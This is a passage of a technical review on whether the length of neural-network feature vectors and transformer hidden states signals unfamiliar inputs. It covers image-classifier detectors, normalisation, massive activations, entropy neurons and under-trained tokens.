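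In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the plain L1 norm had an AUROC of only 0.58 over four unfamiliar collections and missed 95% of the pictures. The negative-aware norm had an AUROC of 0.923 and missed 32%, while the best competing method missed 37%. Almost all of the improvement over the plain norm came from counting the active neurons in the layer tested, and the size of their activations added little. The count alone had an average AUROC of 0.915.

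The large improvement that Park and colleagues measured is specific to a layer in the projection head, a small extra network attached to the main one. On the ordinary final features of a ResNet-50, the negative-aware norm had a slightly lower AUROC (0.86) than the L1 norm (0.87). They suggest that averaging over the image, which produces those final features, makes it harder for training to turn individual neurons off.

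The new formula also does not correct overconfidence. In the earlier made-up layer, the features (4, 4, 0, 0), which fit cat and dog equally, have a negative-aware norm of 4, twice that of the familiar cat picture, (3, 0, 2, 1). Park and colleagues report a related weakness on photographs of textures, which look very different from the objects in ImageNet. Their score had an AUROC of 0.88 on these photographs, while a score based on distance from the training data had 0.97. Dividing that distance by the negative-aware norm gave an average miss rate of 27.5% over all four collections, lower than either score alone.

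### Training that makes length informative

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, changed the training instead of the formula. While the network learns, they rescale every feature vector h to the same length before computing the logits:

features used in training = h / (τ × ‖h‖₂)

The method sets τ = 0.1, which rescales every vector to a length of 10 during training. It applies the same rescaling when it classifies a picture after training. To judge whether the picture is familiar, it instead uses h/τ, which keeps the differences in length, and computes an ordinary confidence score from the resulting logits.

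In a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, familiar pictures had an average feature norm of 6.16 and unfamiliar ones 5.43, a ratio of only 1.13. After the modified training, the averages were 0.90 and 0.15, a ratio of about 6. Dividing by τ gives lengths of 9 and 1.5, and this difference affects the confidence score. In the earlier example with two classes, features of length 9 would give the right class a probability of 99.6%, while features of length 1.5 in the same direction would give it only 71%.

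The average miss rate of the top softmax probability fell from 53.4% to 19.7%, while classification accuracy stayed at about 95%. When Regmi and colleagues also rescaled the vectors for scoring, the miss rate rose to 48.7%, so most of the benefit came from keeping the vectors' lengths during scoring. *Mahalanobis++* reports that Haas, Yolland and Rabus made a similar proposal at about the same time, using the norm itself as the score.

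Regmi and colleagues think that the network learns to activate the features of each class it is trained on, and that an unfamiliar picture's vector stays short because the picture lacks those features. Vector length helped distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures even though the training loss did not depend on length, as in the self-supervised models that Draganov and colleagues studied. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the miss rate fell from 78.9% to 68.2%. Regmi and colleagues tested only small images and caution that the results may not hold for larger ones. Their approach also requires control over training, which most users of a pretrained model do not have.

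### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, is that detectors of this kind recognise new categories by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. This explains why a norm can fall for an object the network has never seen, because few of the patterns the network learned are present. The hypothesis also predicts that a known object can seem new when something blocks its familiar features from view, and that a new object can seem familiar when it shares many features with known ones.

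*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) gives an example in which rockets are the known class. Planes lie close to rockets in the network's feature space, so a detector based on familiarity gives them too low an anomaly score and misses them. If the network learned its features by distinguishing other objects, it may have no neuron that responds to what sets planes apart from rockets. In that case, a better formula applied to the same features cannot recover the difference.

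A familiarity score thus measures how much of a picture the network recognises, which is a different question from whether the picture belongs to a known class. Sivaprasad and Fritz address the gap by adding a second score:

anomaly score = distance from familiar features + w × novelty

The weight w puts the two terms on a comparable scale. The novelty score comes from a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given picture amounts to multiplying the picture by a single set of weights. Training pushes those weights to line up with the parts of the picture that the network uses. The score is one minus the cosine between the weights and the picture, so it rises when much of the picture doesn't match the weights.

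They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks. When the CIFAR-100 classes most similar to CIFAR-10 were used as anomalies, the AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.894 for the best earlier method. The combination was less successful at finding small defects in manufactured objects, where its AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.991 for a method designed for such defects. The familiarity term in these experiments was the distance to the nearest training examples, but a norm has the same limitation because it is computed from the same kind of features.

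### Attacks on familiarity scores

An attacker can add familiar features to a picture. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, using a small convolutional network trained on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They used the top logit as the familiarity score. Without an attack, this score separated new classes from known ones with an AUROC of 0.83.

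The attack changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the top logit. It reduced the AUROC to 0.12 when applied only to pictures of new classes. A version that took repeated steps reduced it to 0.01, almost completely reversing the ranking. Attacks that lowered the scores of pictures of known classes reduced the AUROC to 0.34 with one step and 0.06 with repeated steps.

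When the attacker raised the scores of all pictures, known and new, the ranking stayed mostly the same because both groups rose together. But a detector using a threshold chosen before the attack would still have failed. The attack raised the median score above 99% of the original scores, so the detector would have accepted most of the pictures, including the new ones.

Enevoldsen and colleagues did not test the feature norm, but it is probably vulnerable in the same way. Park and colleagues' theorem ties the L1 norm to the top logit of a hidden classifier, and Kang and colleagues found that adversarial digits had larger representations than ordinary ones at every layer. Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried using the attack for detection by measuring how much it changed a picture's top logit. This gave an AUROC of 0.81, no better than the original logit, and the two scores were strongly correlated.

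### When unfamiliar photographs have longer vectors

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) questions the basic premise that familiar images have longer feature vectors. It compared ImageNet photographs with photographs from NINCO, a collection of natural images that excludes ImageNet's objects. In several modern classifiers, including some trained on ImageNet alone and some pretrained on additional data, the NINCO photographs tended to have longer feature vectors than the ImageNet ones. Synthetic noise images had fairly short vectors in most of the models.

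In such a model, a norm detector would flag noise but rank many photographs of unknown objects as more familiar than photographs of known ones. The study attributes the earlier evidence that OOD inputs have smaller norms largely to simple networks and very long training. Its main comparison of 16 scores did not include a plain norm, so it does not establish how often a norm detector would miss OOD inputs in these models.

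The study's main subject is a different kind of detector, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each known class:

squared distance to class c = (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

Here φ is the image's feature vector, μ_c is the average vector for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around their class averages. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives deviations less weight in directions where familiar images vary a lot. The detector flags an image if it is far from even the nearest class. The method models each class's features as normally distributed, with the same covariance matrix for every class.

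Distance detectors can share the problems of norm detectors, even though they use a vector's position as well as its length. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the distance rose and fell with the norm for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many of the unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them as familiar. Its miss rate on NINCO was 58.2%.

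#### The rescaling experiment

To test whether length was responsible, the researchers multiplied the feature vectors of the unfamiliar images by a constant, which changes only their length, and left the familiar ones unchanged. Doubling the vectors made the detector catch every unfamiliar image, and halving them made it accept every one. It also accepted them all when the constant was zero, even though this turns each vector into zeros and so removes all information about what the image shows.

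A vector of zeros can look familiar to a detector that measures distance from the class average. Suppose 100 features vary independently around that average, each with a variance of 1. Each feature adds about 1 to a familiar image's squared distance from the average, so the squared distance averages 100. If the detector flags squared distances above about 124, it flags an unfamiliar image that differs from the class average by a squared distance of 150, in a direction at right angles to the class average. But if the class average is only 3 units from zero, a vector of zeros has a squared distance of 9, so the detector doesn't flag it.

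| Length of the unfamiliar vector | Squared distance from the class average | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|
| doubled | 609 | flag |
| unchanged | 150 | flag |
| halved | 40 | accept |
| zero | 9 | accept |

Shortening the vector shrinks its deviations in all 100 directions, which outweighs the small distance between zero and the class average. The vector of zeros is therefore closer to the average than ordinary members of the class are. If the class averages were much further from zero than the usual scatter of the features, shortening a vector would move it away from every class, and the detector would flag it.

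Plain images can therefore escape detection. An all-black image, for example, tends to activate few features, so it has a short vector. The study ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The distance detector failed 10 of the tests in a SwinV2 model and 14 in a vision transformer based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions.

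#### Why removing the length helps

The remedy, also called Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its L2 norm, both when estimating the class averages and covariance and when scoring a new image. Every vector then has length 1, so a short vector can no longer make an image look familiar. The modified detector passed all 17 synthetic tests in both models.

Normalising also makes the features fit the method's assumptions better. If each class followed a normal distribution in SwinV2-B's 1,024-dimensional feature space, the lengths of its vectors would vary little. The actual lengths varied widely, both within and between classes, and some were far from the average. A single covariance matrix fitted to all the classes was therefore too broad for some and too narrow for others. A measure of how far the classes departed from this shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after normalisation.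 The familiar images that the detector wrongly flagged also came from more classes, 728 of the 1,000 instead of 634.

| Classifier | Miss rate on NINCO, original features | Miss rate on NINCO, normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ViT-B16, based on CLIP | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg2" training | 69.8% | 45.9% |
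| Average of 44 classifiers | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Normalisation lowered the miss rate, averaged over NINCO and four other datasets, in 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with "augreg", which combines altered copies of the training images with techniques to limit overfitting. Their feature norms already varied little and had no visible relation to the distance score, so normalisation had nothing to correct.

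The "augreg2" model started from the same pretrained network as the smaller of these two exceptions but was fine-tuned on ImageNet with a different learning rate and different image augmentations. It classified ImageNet slightly more accurately (85.1% vs. 84.5%), but its feature norms varied much more, and the original distance detector missed more than twice as many NINCO images. Models with the same architecture and pretraining can therefore differ greatly in how useful their feature norms are, and classification accuracy does not reveal the difference.

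Removing the length improved detection here but more than doubled the miss rate in Regmi and colleagues' experiment. Their training had made length a strong sign of familiarity, so normalising before scoring discarded useful information. In most of the 44 ready-made classifiers, length varied for other reasons and interfered with the distance. The detector's formula alone is not enough to tell which situation applies to an existing model, so users have to measure how norms behave in that model.

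### How rankings change with the model

Broader comparisons confirm that no single detector is best in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using four familiar datasets and several training methods. It used CLIP to sort the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from each familiar one.

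In the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best on near collections. Scores based on a picture's position relative to training examples or class boundaries were more competitive on more distant collections. In the finetuned vision transformers, other scores worked best, mainly ones that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the directions in which familiar features usually vary.

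Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe an earlier comparison in which Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. No detector was best for every training recipe. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to the standard recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that used strong regularisation to raise accuracy further.

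Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace part of the variation to neural collapse, a pattern in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their average and the class averages line up with the final layer's weights. Scores based on class averages or boundaries did better in more collapsed networks. Where collapse was weaker, the better scores were those based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature distribution. The correlation between measures of collapse and the detector rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across training methods.

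This relationship could help a developer choose a detector without having unfamiliar examples to test it on. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, to recommend a shortlist of detectors based on eight measures of collapse, then applied it to ResNet-18 models. The gap between the best detector on each shortlist and the best one available was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector used everywhere. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because it uses the best detector on each shortlist, and a developer would still have to work out which one that was.

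The rankings changed again when the task was to find the classifier's own mistakes. Simple scores based on output probabilities did best in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, ahead of the more elaborate scores that had been best at detecting unfamiliar images.

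## What does the size of a hidden state mean inside a transformer?

An image classifier computes its logits from unnormalized features, so longer features make it more confident. Most language models normalize a hidden state before any later computation uses it, which removes its length. A long hidden state therefore doesn't necessarily mean a confident prediction. Much of its length comes from things unrelated to the question, such as the layer and the token's position in the text.

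### Every block rescales its input

Most current language models use a design called pre-norm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the version used in the Llama models, which many other open models follow. The attention and feed-forward blocks both update the hidden state h in the same way:

new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Here F is the block's own computation, and RMSNorm is an operation that gives every vector the same length:

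RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the L2 norm. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, every rescaled vector has a length of √4,096 = 64. After the last block, the model rescales the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U:

logits = U · RMSNorm(final h)

If we multiply the final hidden state by a positive constant c, the constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator of RMSNorm and cancels:

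RMSNorm(c × h) = √d × c × h / (c × ‖h‖) = RMSNorm(h)

The logits and probabilities stay the same. In the earlier two-class classifier, increasing the norm of the features from 2 to 10 raised the probability of the right class from 77% to 99.8%. With RMSNorm before its final weights, that classifier would give the same probability at both norms.

Real implementations differ slightly from this formula. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) includes a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact for very short vectors. Models also multiply each rescaled coordinate by a learned weight, but these weights are the same for every input, so they do not restore the lost length.

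Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate from every coordinate before rescaling. Adding 10 to both coordinates of (1, −1) gives (11, 9) and raises the norm from 1.4 to 14.2, but LayerNorm turns both vectors into the same output. Jiang and colleagues use this property to convert LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models that compute the same function. Two models can therefore give identical answers while their hidden states have different norms. The difference is probably small in practice. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that, on average, the hidden states had no component in the direction that LayerNorm removes.

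Rescaling a hidden state at an earlier layer does have an effect. The next block receives the same normalised input as before, so it produces the same update, but the model adds that update to a longer vector:

c × h + F(RMSNorm(h)) = c × (h + F(RMSNorm(h)) / c)

If a state is scaled by c before an update is added, the next normalisation removes the overall scale, and the update counts 1/c as much. For example, adding the update (0, 3) to the state (4, 0) turns it by 37 degrees, but adding it to (8, 0) turns it by only 21 degrees. A longer intermediate state is therefore harder for later blocks to turn.

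*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats it as a flaw that normalisation removes the hidden state's length from each block's input, because a block needs that length to scale its update appropriately. It proposes an architecture in which each layer's contribution does not depend on the current norm. In an ordinary pre-norm model, later blocks cannot directly use a low norm as a warning, so any link between the norm and familiarity has to arise indirectly.

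### Why the norm grows with depth

A hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector and every update so far, and it usually gets longer as updates are added. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of this. If L updates each have length 1 and point in independent random directions, their sum has a length of about √L, which is about 8 after 64 updates.

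In trained models, the norm can grow faster than the √L rule implies. Under that rule, each further update lengthens the vector by a smaller percentage. But *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an observation by Heimersheim and Turner that the norm grows exponentially in several models, by a roughly constant percentage per layer. Franke and colleagues suggest this happens because a later block has to write a larger update to have much effect on a state that is already long.

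The norm grows at different rates in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it grew by a factor of 4.3 over the layers analysed in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. A norm of 100 could therefore be high at one layer and low at another, and a threshold set for one model does not apply to another.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten school mathematics problems. The updates seemed to grow more slowly than the hidden state. Relative to the state, they were fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues point to weight decay as one cause, because it discourages the larger weights that later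 layers would need for their updates to grow as fast as the state.

Suppose a hidden state has a norm of 100, and a block normally adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it. The new norm is √(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5. If an unfamiliar name halves the length of the update, the new norm is about 100.1, only 0.4% smaller. Measuring the update itself, or the activations inside the block, would therefore reveal much more about unfamiliarity than measuring the hidden state's norm.

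Some newer designs limit the growth. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) normalises the output of each block as well as its input, then rescales the hidden state according to how many updates it contains. If every update has the same length, the norm of their sum depends only on their directions. Two updates of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they point the same way and 1.41 if they are at right angles. An unfamiliar input could no longer shorten the hidden state by producing weaker updates, but it could still change how closely their directions align.

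*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team behind the Kimi models replaced the plain sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted combination, using attention to compute the weights. Results about norms in ordinary pre-norm models may not apply to designs like these.

### A few huge coordinates

For some tokens, two coordinates out of thousands account for nearly the whole norm. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state.

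In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appear only at the first token of a text, always in the same two coordinates. Their averages over 100 texts were −1,277.5 and −787.8, which give a combined norm of about 1,501. If each of the other 5,118 coordinates had the median magnitude of 0.4, their combined norm would be only about 29. Doubling all of them would raise the full vector's norm by less than 0.1%, so almost anything the model had computed about the input could change without visibly affecting this token's norm.

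The model needs the massive values as constants, and they carry very little information about the input. The larger one in LLaMA2-13B had a standard deviation of only 14.6, about 1% of its size. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their averages, the model's mean accuracy on five benchmarks stayed at 68.9%. Setting the activations to zero reduced accuracy to 36.8% and left the model unable to predict ordinary text.

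The location of massive activations depends on the model. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they can also appear at other punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of". Adding a comma to a question could therefore change the average norm over its tokens. Even a measurement at the last token could be affected if the prompt ends with a line break.

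Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how massive activations form and disappear. One or two early blocks add the huge values to the hidden state, where they remain through most of the network because later blocks only add to it. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth block adds the values and the 62nd removes them. A plot of the first token's norm against depth would therefore rise suddenly, plateau for most of the network and fall suddenly, whatever the text was about.

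They also placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text. More than 98% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from languages with little training data. The vectors for these characters were still close to their random starting values, probably because training had seldom updated them. This links low norm to poor coverage in training, but only for single characters in the first position. It does not help with a name like Wilson Brown, which consists of common tokens.

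Researchers are still studying why training produces such values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues connect them to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. After normalisation, a vector with two huge coordinates is almost the same in every text, so attention heads can use it as a fixed default when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Massive activations are not essential for attention sinks. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation after each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the model predicted text slightly better and kept nearly the same share of attention sinks.

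*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that, during training, the gradient passing back through RMSNorm is at most a constant divided by the root-mean-square size of the hidden state. Larger hidden states therefore receive smaller corrections, and massive activations may protect the model from the large gradients that attention sinks create. Draganov and colleagues found the same inverse relation in self-supervised image models, where it gave frequently trained embeddings larger norms. Familiar inputs could in principle increase the norm of a language model's final hidden state in the same way, but everything else that changes the norm could hide this effect.

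Some recent models have no massive activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 but not in GPT-OSS or Qwen3-Next, whose largest activation was 38.5. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next both have changes to attention that make a default token less necessary. All four models still had what Qiu and colleagues call residual sinks, which are fixed coordinates that are unusually large for most tokens. These still contribute to norms when the first token is left out.

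Qiu and colleagues argue that these large coordinates act mainly through normalisation. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same length, so one large coordinate makes all the others smaller. The learned weight that follows can then shrink the large coordinate itself almost to zero. They found weights as low as 0.006 for such coordinates, compared with an average of about 1. When they capped activations at 100 while training a 2-billion-parameter model, training failed, which suggests the model relied on this rescaling.

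### Entropy neurons and flatter predictions

The same mechanism at the end of the network lets a model adjust its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a small set of neurons in the last feed-forward block that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Each neuron in that block adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. The entropy neurons' vectors are unusually long but have almost no direct effect on the logits.

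In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state's 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the hidden state contribute almost nothing to any logit. Entropy neurons add to the hidden state almost exclusively in these directions. This makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation divides the part that affects the logits by a larger number, and all the logits move closer together.

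In a made-up model, the final hidden state has three coordinates and there are two possible tokens. The two logits are 10 times the first two coordinates after RMSNorm, and the third coordinate has no direct effect on them. The hidden state (3, 4, 0) has a norm of 5. RMSNorm turns it into √3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives logits of 10.4 and 13.9 and a probability of 0.97 for the second token. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the norm rises to 13, the logits fall to 4.0 and 5.3, and the probability of the second token drops to 0.79.

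| Final hidden state | Norm | Logits | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 10.4 and 13.9 | 0.97 |
| (6, 8, 0) | 10 | 10.4 and 13.9 | 0.97 |
| (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 4.0 and 5.3 | 0.79 |
| (6, 8, 12) | 15.6 | 6.7 and 8.9 | 0.90 |

The entropy neuron reverses the classifier pattern, so a longer vector goes with lower confidence. But in the bottom row, doubling the first two coordinates while the third stays at 12 raises both the norm and the confidence, so neither pattern holds in general. Confidence depends on the share of the vector that lies in directions the unembedding responds to, and the norm alone does not determine that share.

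To test whether entropy neurons work through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm divisor frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some, most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

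These neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. One of the strongest in GPT-2 small slightly increased the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented very high losses when the model was confidently wrong. In another experiment, Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. The model became much more confident during the copy, since it could predict each token from the first occurrence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to a further 70%.

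The neuron adds more length when the text is copied and therefore highly predictable. This added length holds the model's confidence down, but the model is still more confident than it was on the text's first occurrence. A researcher who compared only norms and probabilities might wrongly conclude that the added length makes the model confident.

A model can also become less confident without using the norm. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that shift the logits directly, moving the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies in the training data. In Pythia 410M, less confident predictions tended to be closer to those frequencies. This resembles the drift towards the best constant answer that Kang and colleagues found in classifiers, since token frequencies are the best constant answer for a language model that ignores its context.

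### What happens without LayerNorm

If normalisation separates length from confidence, removing it should reconnect them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from four sizes of GPT-2. In each LayerNorm step, they replaced division by the vector's standard deviation with division by a fixed number, changing one step at a time and fine-tuning the model in between. On text whose tokens all occurred in the fine-tuning data, the models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with it.

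In models without LayerNorm, a longer final hidden state produces larger differences between logits, as in a classifier. Entropy neurons should stop working in these models, because they add length to the vector and rely on LayerNorm to shrink the part that affects the logits. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2 medium. Fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their average activations changed the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

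The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The loss of the entropy neurons may explain only part of this. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network also handle inputs of varying length less well. Fine-tuning alone weakened the entropy neurons in a comparison model that kept LayerNorm.

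Without LayerNorm, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, a broad text collection, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was almost normal, so a very small number of cases caused the difference. Leaving out texts with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning collection, such as control characters, brought the average down to 2.4. Losses large enough to raise the average to 130 require enormous logits, which without normalisation require very long hidden states. The unfamiliar tokens therefore probably made the vectors longer, whereas in classifiers unfamiliar inputs usually make them shorter. With RMSNorm, no logit can exceed √d times the length of that token's row in the unembedding, whatever the input.

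Removing LayerNorm also reduced the first token's norm. In GPT-2 medium, that norm reached about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between about 300 and 500 without it. Training included an extra penalty that encouraged similar norms across tokens, but the first token's norm also fell in experiments without the penalty. The model without LayerNorm predicted text nearly as well, so most of the first token's original norm was not needed to represent the text.

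### The last state that the software returns

Common software returns a list of hidden states, one for each layer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) report in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that the last entry has already passed through the final normalisation, so researchers can easily measure the wrong norm by treating that entry as the output of the last block.

The length of a hidden state after the final normalization tells us little about the state that the last block produced. Without the normalization's learned weights, that length would be 64 for every token in a model with 4,096 coordinates. The learned weights add some variation, but it depends only on the vector's direction. If the weights for two coordinates are 2 and 0.5, a vector along the first comes out four times as long as a vector along the second, even if both had the same length before. Researchers who used these norms to detect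 unfamiliar names could therefore find a difference caused by direction and attribute it to size.

Ruscio and Thompson found this problem in an earlier version of their own work, where they had normalised the last entry a second time before computing logits. Rescaling a vector twice is harmless, but the second normalisation also applies the learned weights again. Across eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the top token computed this way matched the model's real top token in only 16% to 88% of cases. When they instead captured the state just before the final normalisation and normalised it once, the tokens matched in 96% to 100% of cases. They withdrew one of their conclusions as a result.

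Recomputing the model's logits in this way is a useful check on measured norms, but a close match does not guarantee that the norm is right. If the learned weights were all nearly equal, applying them twice would hardly change the predictions, so the logits would look correct even though the original length was missing.

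## Which activation statistics separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs in a language model?

A vector's length, or norm, can indicate unfamiliarity at the start of a language model, where the model looks up a stored vector for each token. Tokens that rarely occurred in training tend to have unusually short vectors there. Few studies have directly tested the norm deeper in the network. Researchers have had more success with statistics that measure how evenly activation spreads over neurons, regardless of the vector's length.

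### Tokens that training missed

Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, using a smaller collection of text. If that collection differs from the model's training data, some tokens, most famously "SolidGoldMagikarp", hardly ever appear in training. Such a token in a prompt can make the model invent an answer or produce garbled text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic ways to find these under-trained tokens.

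A simple indicator of familiarity is the L2 norm of a token's input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. In most models, a training step computes corrections only for the embeddings of tokens in the current text. The other embeddings change only through weight decay, which shrinks them slightly at every step. If weight decay removes 0.003% per step, an embedding that never occurs in 100,000 steps ends up at about 5% of its original length. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value, whose length is typically also small.

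This indicator does not suit models that use one matrix both for input embeddings and as the unembedding. In these models every token's vector changes at every step, because training pushes down the logits of all the tokens that do not come next. Tokens that never come next move in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo look for that direction instead. They average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, and compute

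cosine distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ × ‖u‖)

where e is a token's vector and u is the average for the unused tokens. A small distance suggests that the token is under-trained.

Both indicators rank tokens but don't provide a threshold, so Land and Bartolo check the most suspicious 2% by prompting the model. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input and shows it copying the token many times. A well-trained token should then be almost certain to come next. If a token's probability stays below 1% in all three prompts they use, they count it as under-trained.

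Land and Bartolo compared the indicators with token counts from the public training data of OLMo v1.7 7B. The indicators correlated strongly with frequency across ten orders of magnitude, so they were informative about common tokens as well as rare ones. Prompting the model confirmed that 175 of the 993 tokens with the shortest embeddings were under-trained. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens found only 16 more.

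The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on how well the vocabulary matches the training data. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary was built from the same data used to train the model, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. Qwen1.5 32B, which extended a vocabulary built by OpenAI, had 2,450 among 2,966.

The norm's meaning also depends on training details that developers often don't document. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output vectors. Training for the Pythia models applied weight decay only to the weights used in each step, so their unused embeddings are short but not close to zero.

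Each token has its own embedding vector, which training lengthens only when that token occurs. A small embedding norm can therefore indicate that a string of characters is rare, but not that a name made of common tokens, such as Wilson Brown, is unfamiliar.

### The plain norm inside the network

Cheang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the hidden-state norm. They gave LLaMA-3-8B unfinished factual sentences, such as one about where a person was born, and averaged the L2 norm over the tokens of the person's name. They then compared the norms for correct answers with those for two kinds of error.

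To separate the errors, they stopped later tokens from attending to the name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they concluded that the model had relied on an association with the name, as when it says Obama was born in Chicago. If the change was smaller, they concluded that the answer had little to do with the name.

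When the wrong answer had little to do with the name, the norm was lower than for correct answers in nearly every layer, and about 95% as large in layers 10 to 15. When the wrong answer relied on an association with the name, the norm was about the same as for correct answers. Errors without an association made up 94% of all answers about the least popular subjects, so the lower norm fits the idea that unfamiliar names produce hidden states with lower norms.

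A 5% gap between two averages could make a good or poor detector, depending on how much the norms vary within each group. If the norms in both groups were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%, the AUROC would be about 0.96, but with a standard deviation of 10% it would be only 0.64. The norms were also measured at the name itself, where unusual spelling can affect them.

Detectors that combine many signals add little evidence about the norm. Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, include hidden-state norms among the 18 features of a detector trained on 72,135 examples. Such a detector can score well even if the norm contributes little. The norms also come from a separate small model that reads text another model has already written, so they don't measure activations in the model that wrote it.

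### How widely activation spreads

Brzezinka tested whether the Polish Bielik models activate a small set of neurons strongly when recalling something familiar, and many neurons more weakly when given an unfamiliar name. If so, the dispersion of the activations would differ even if their norm stayed the same.

The study used four models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The 7B model is a compressed version of a larger one. The inputs covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. The prompts for people asked in Polish who the person was and requested a one-sentence answer.

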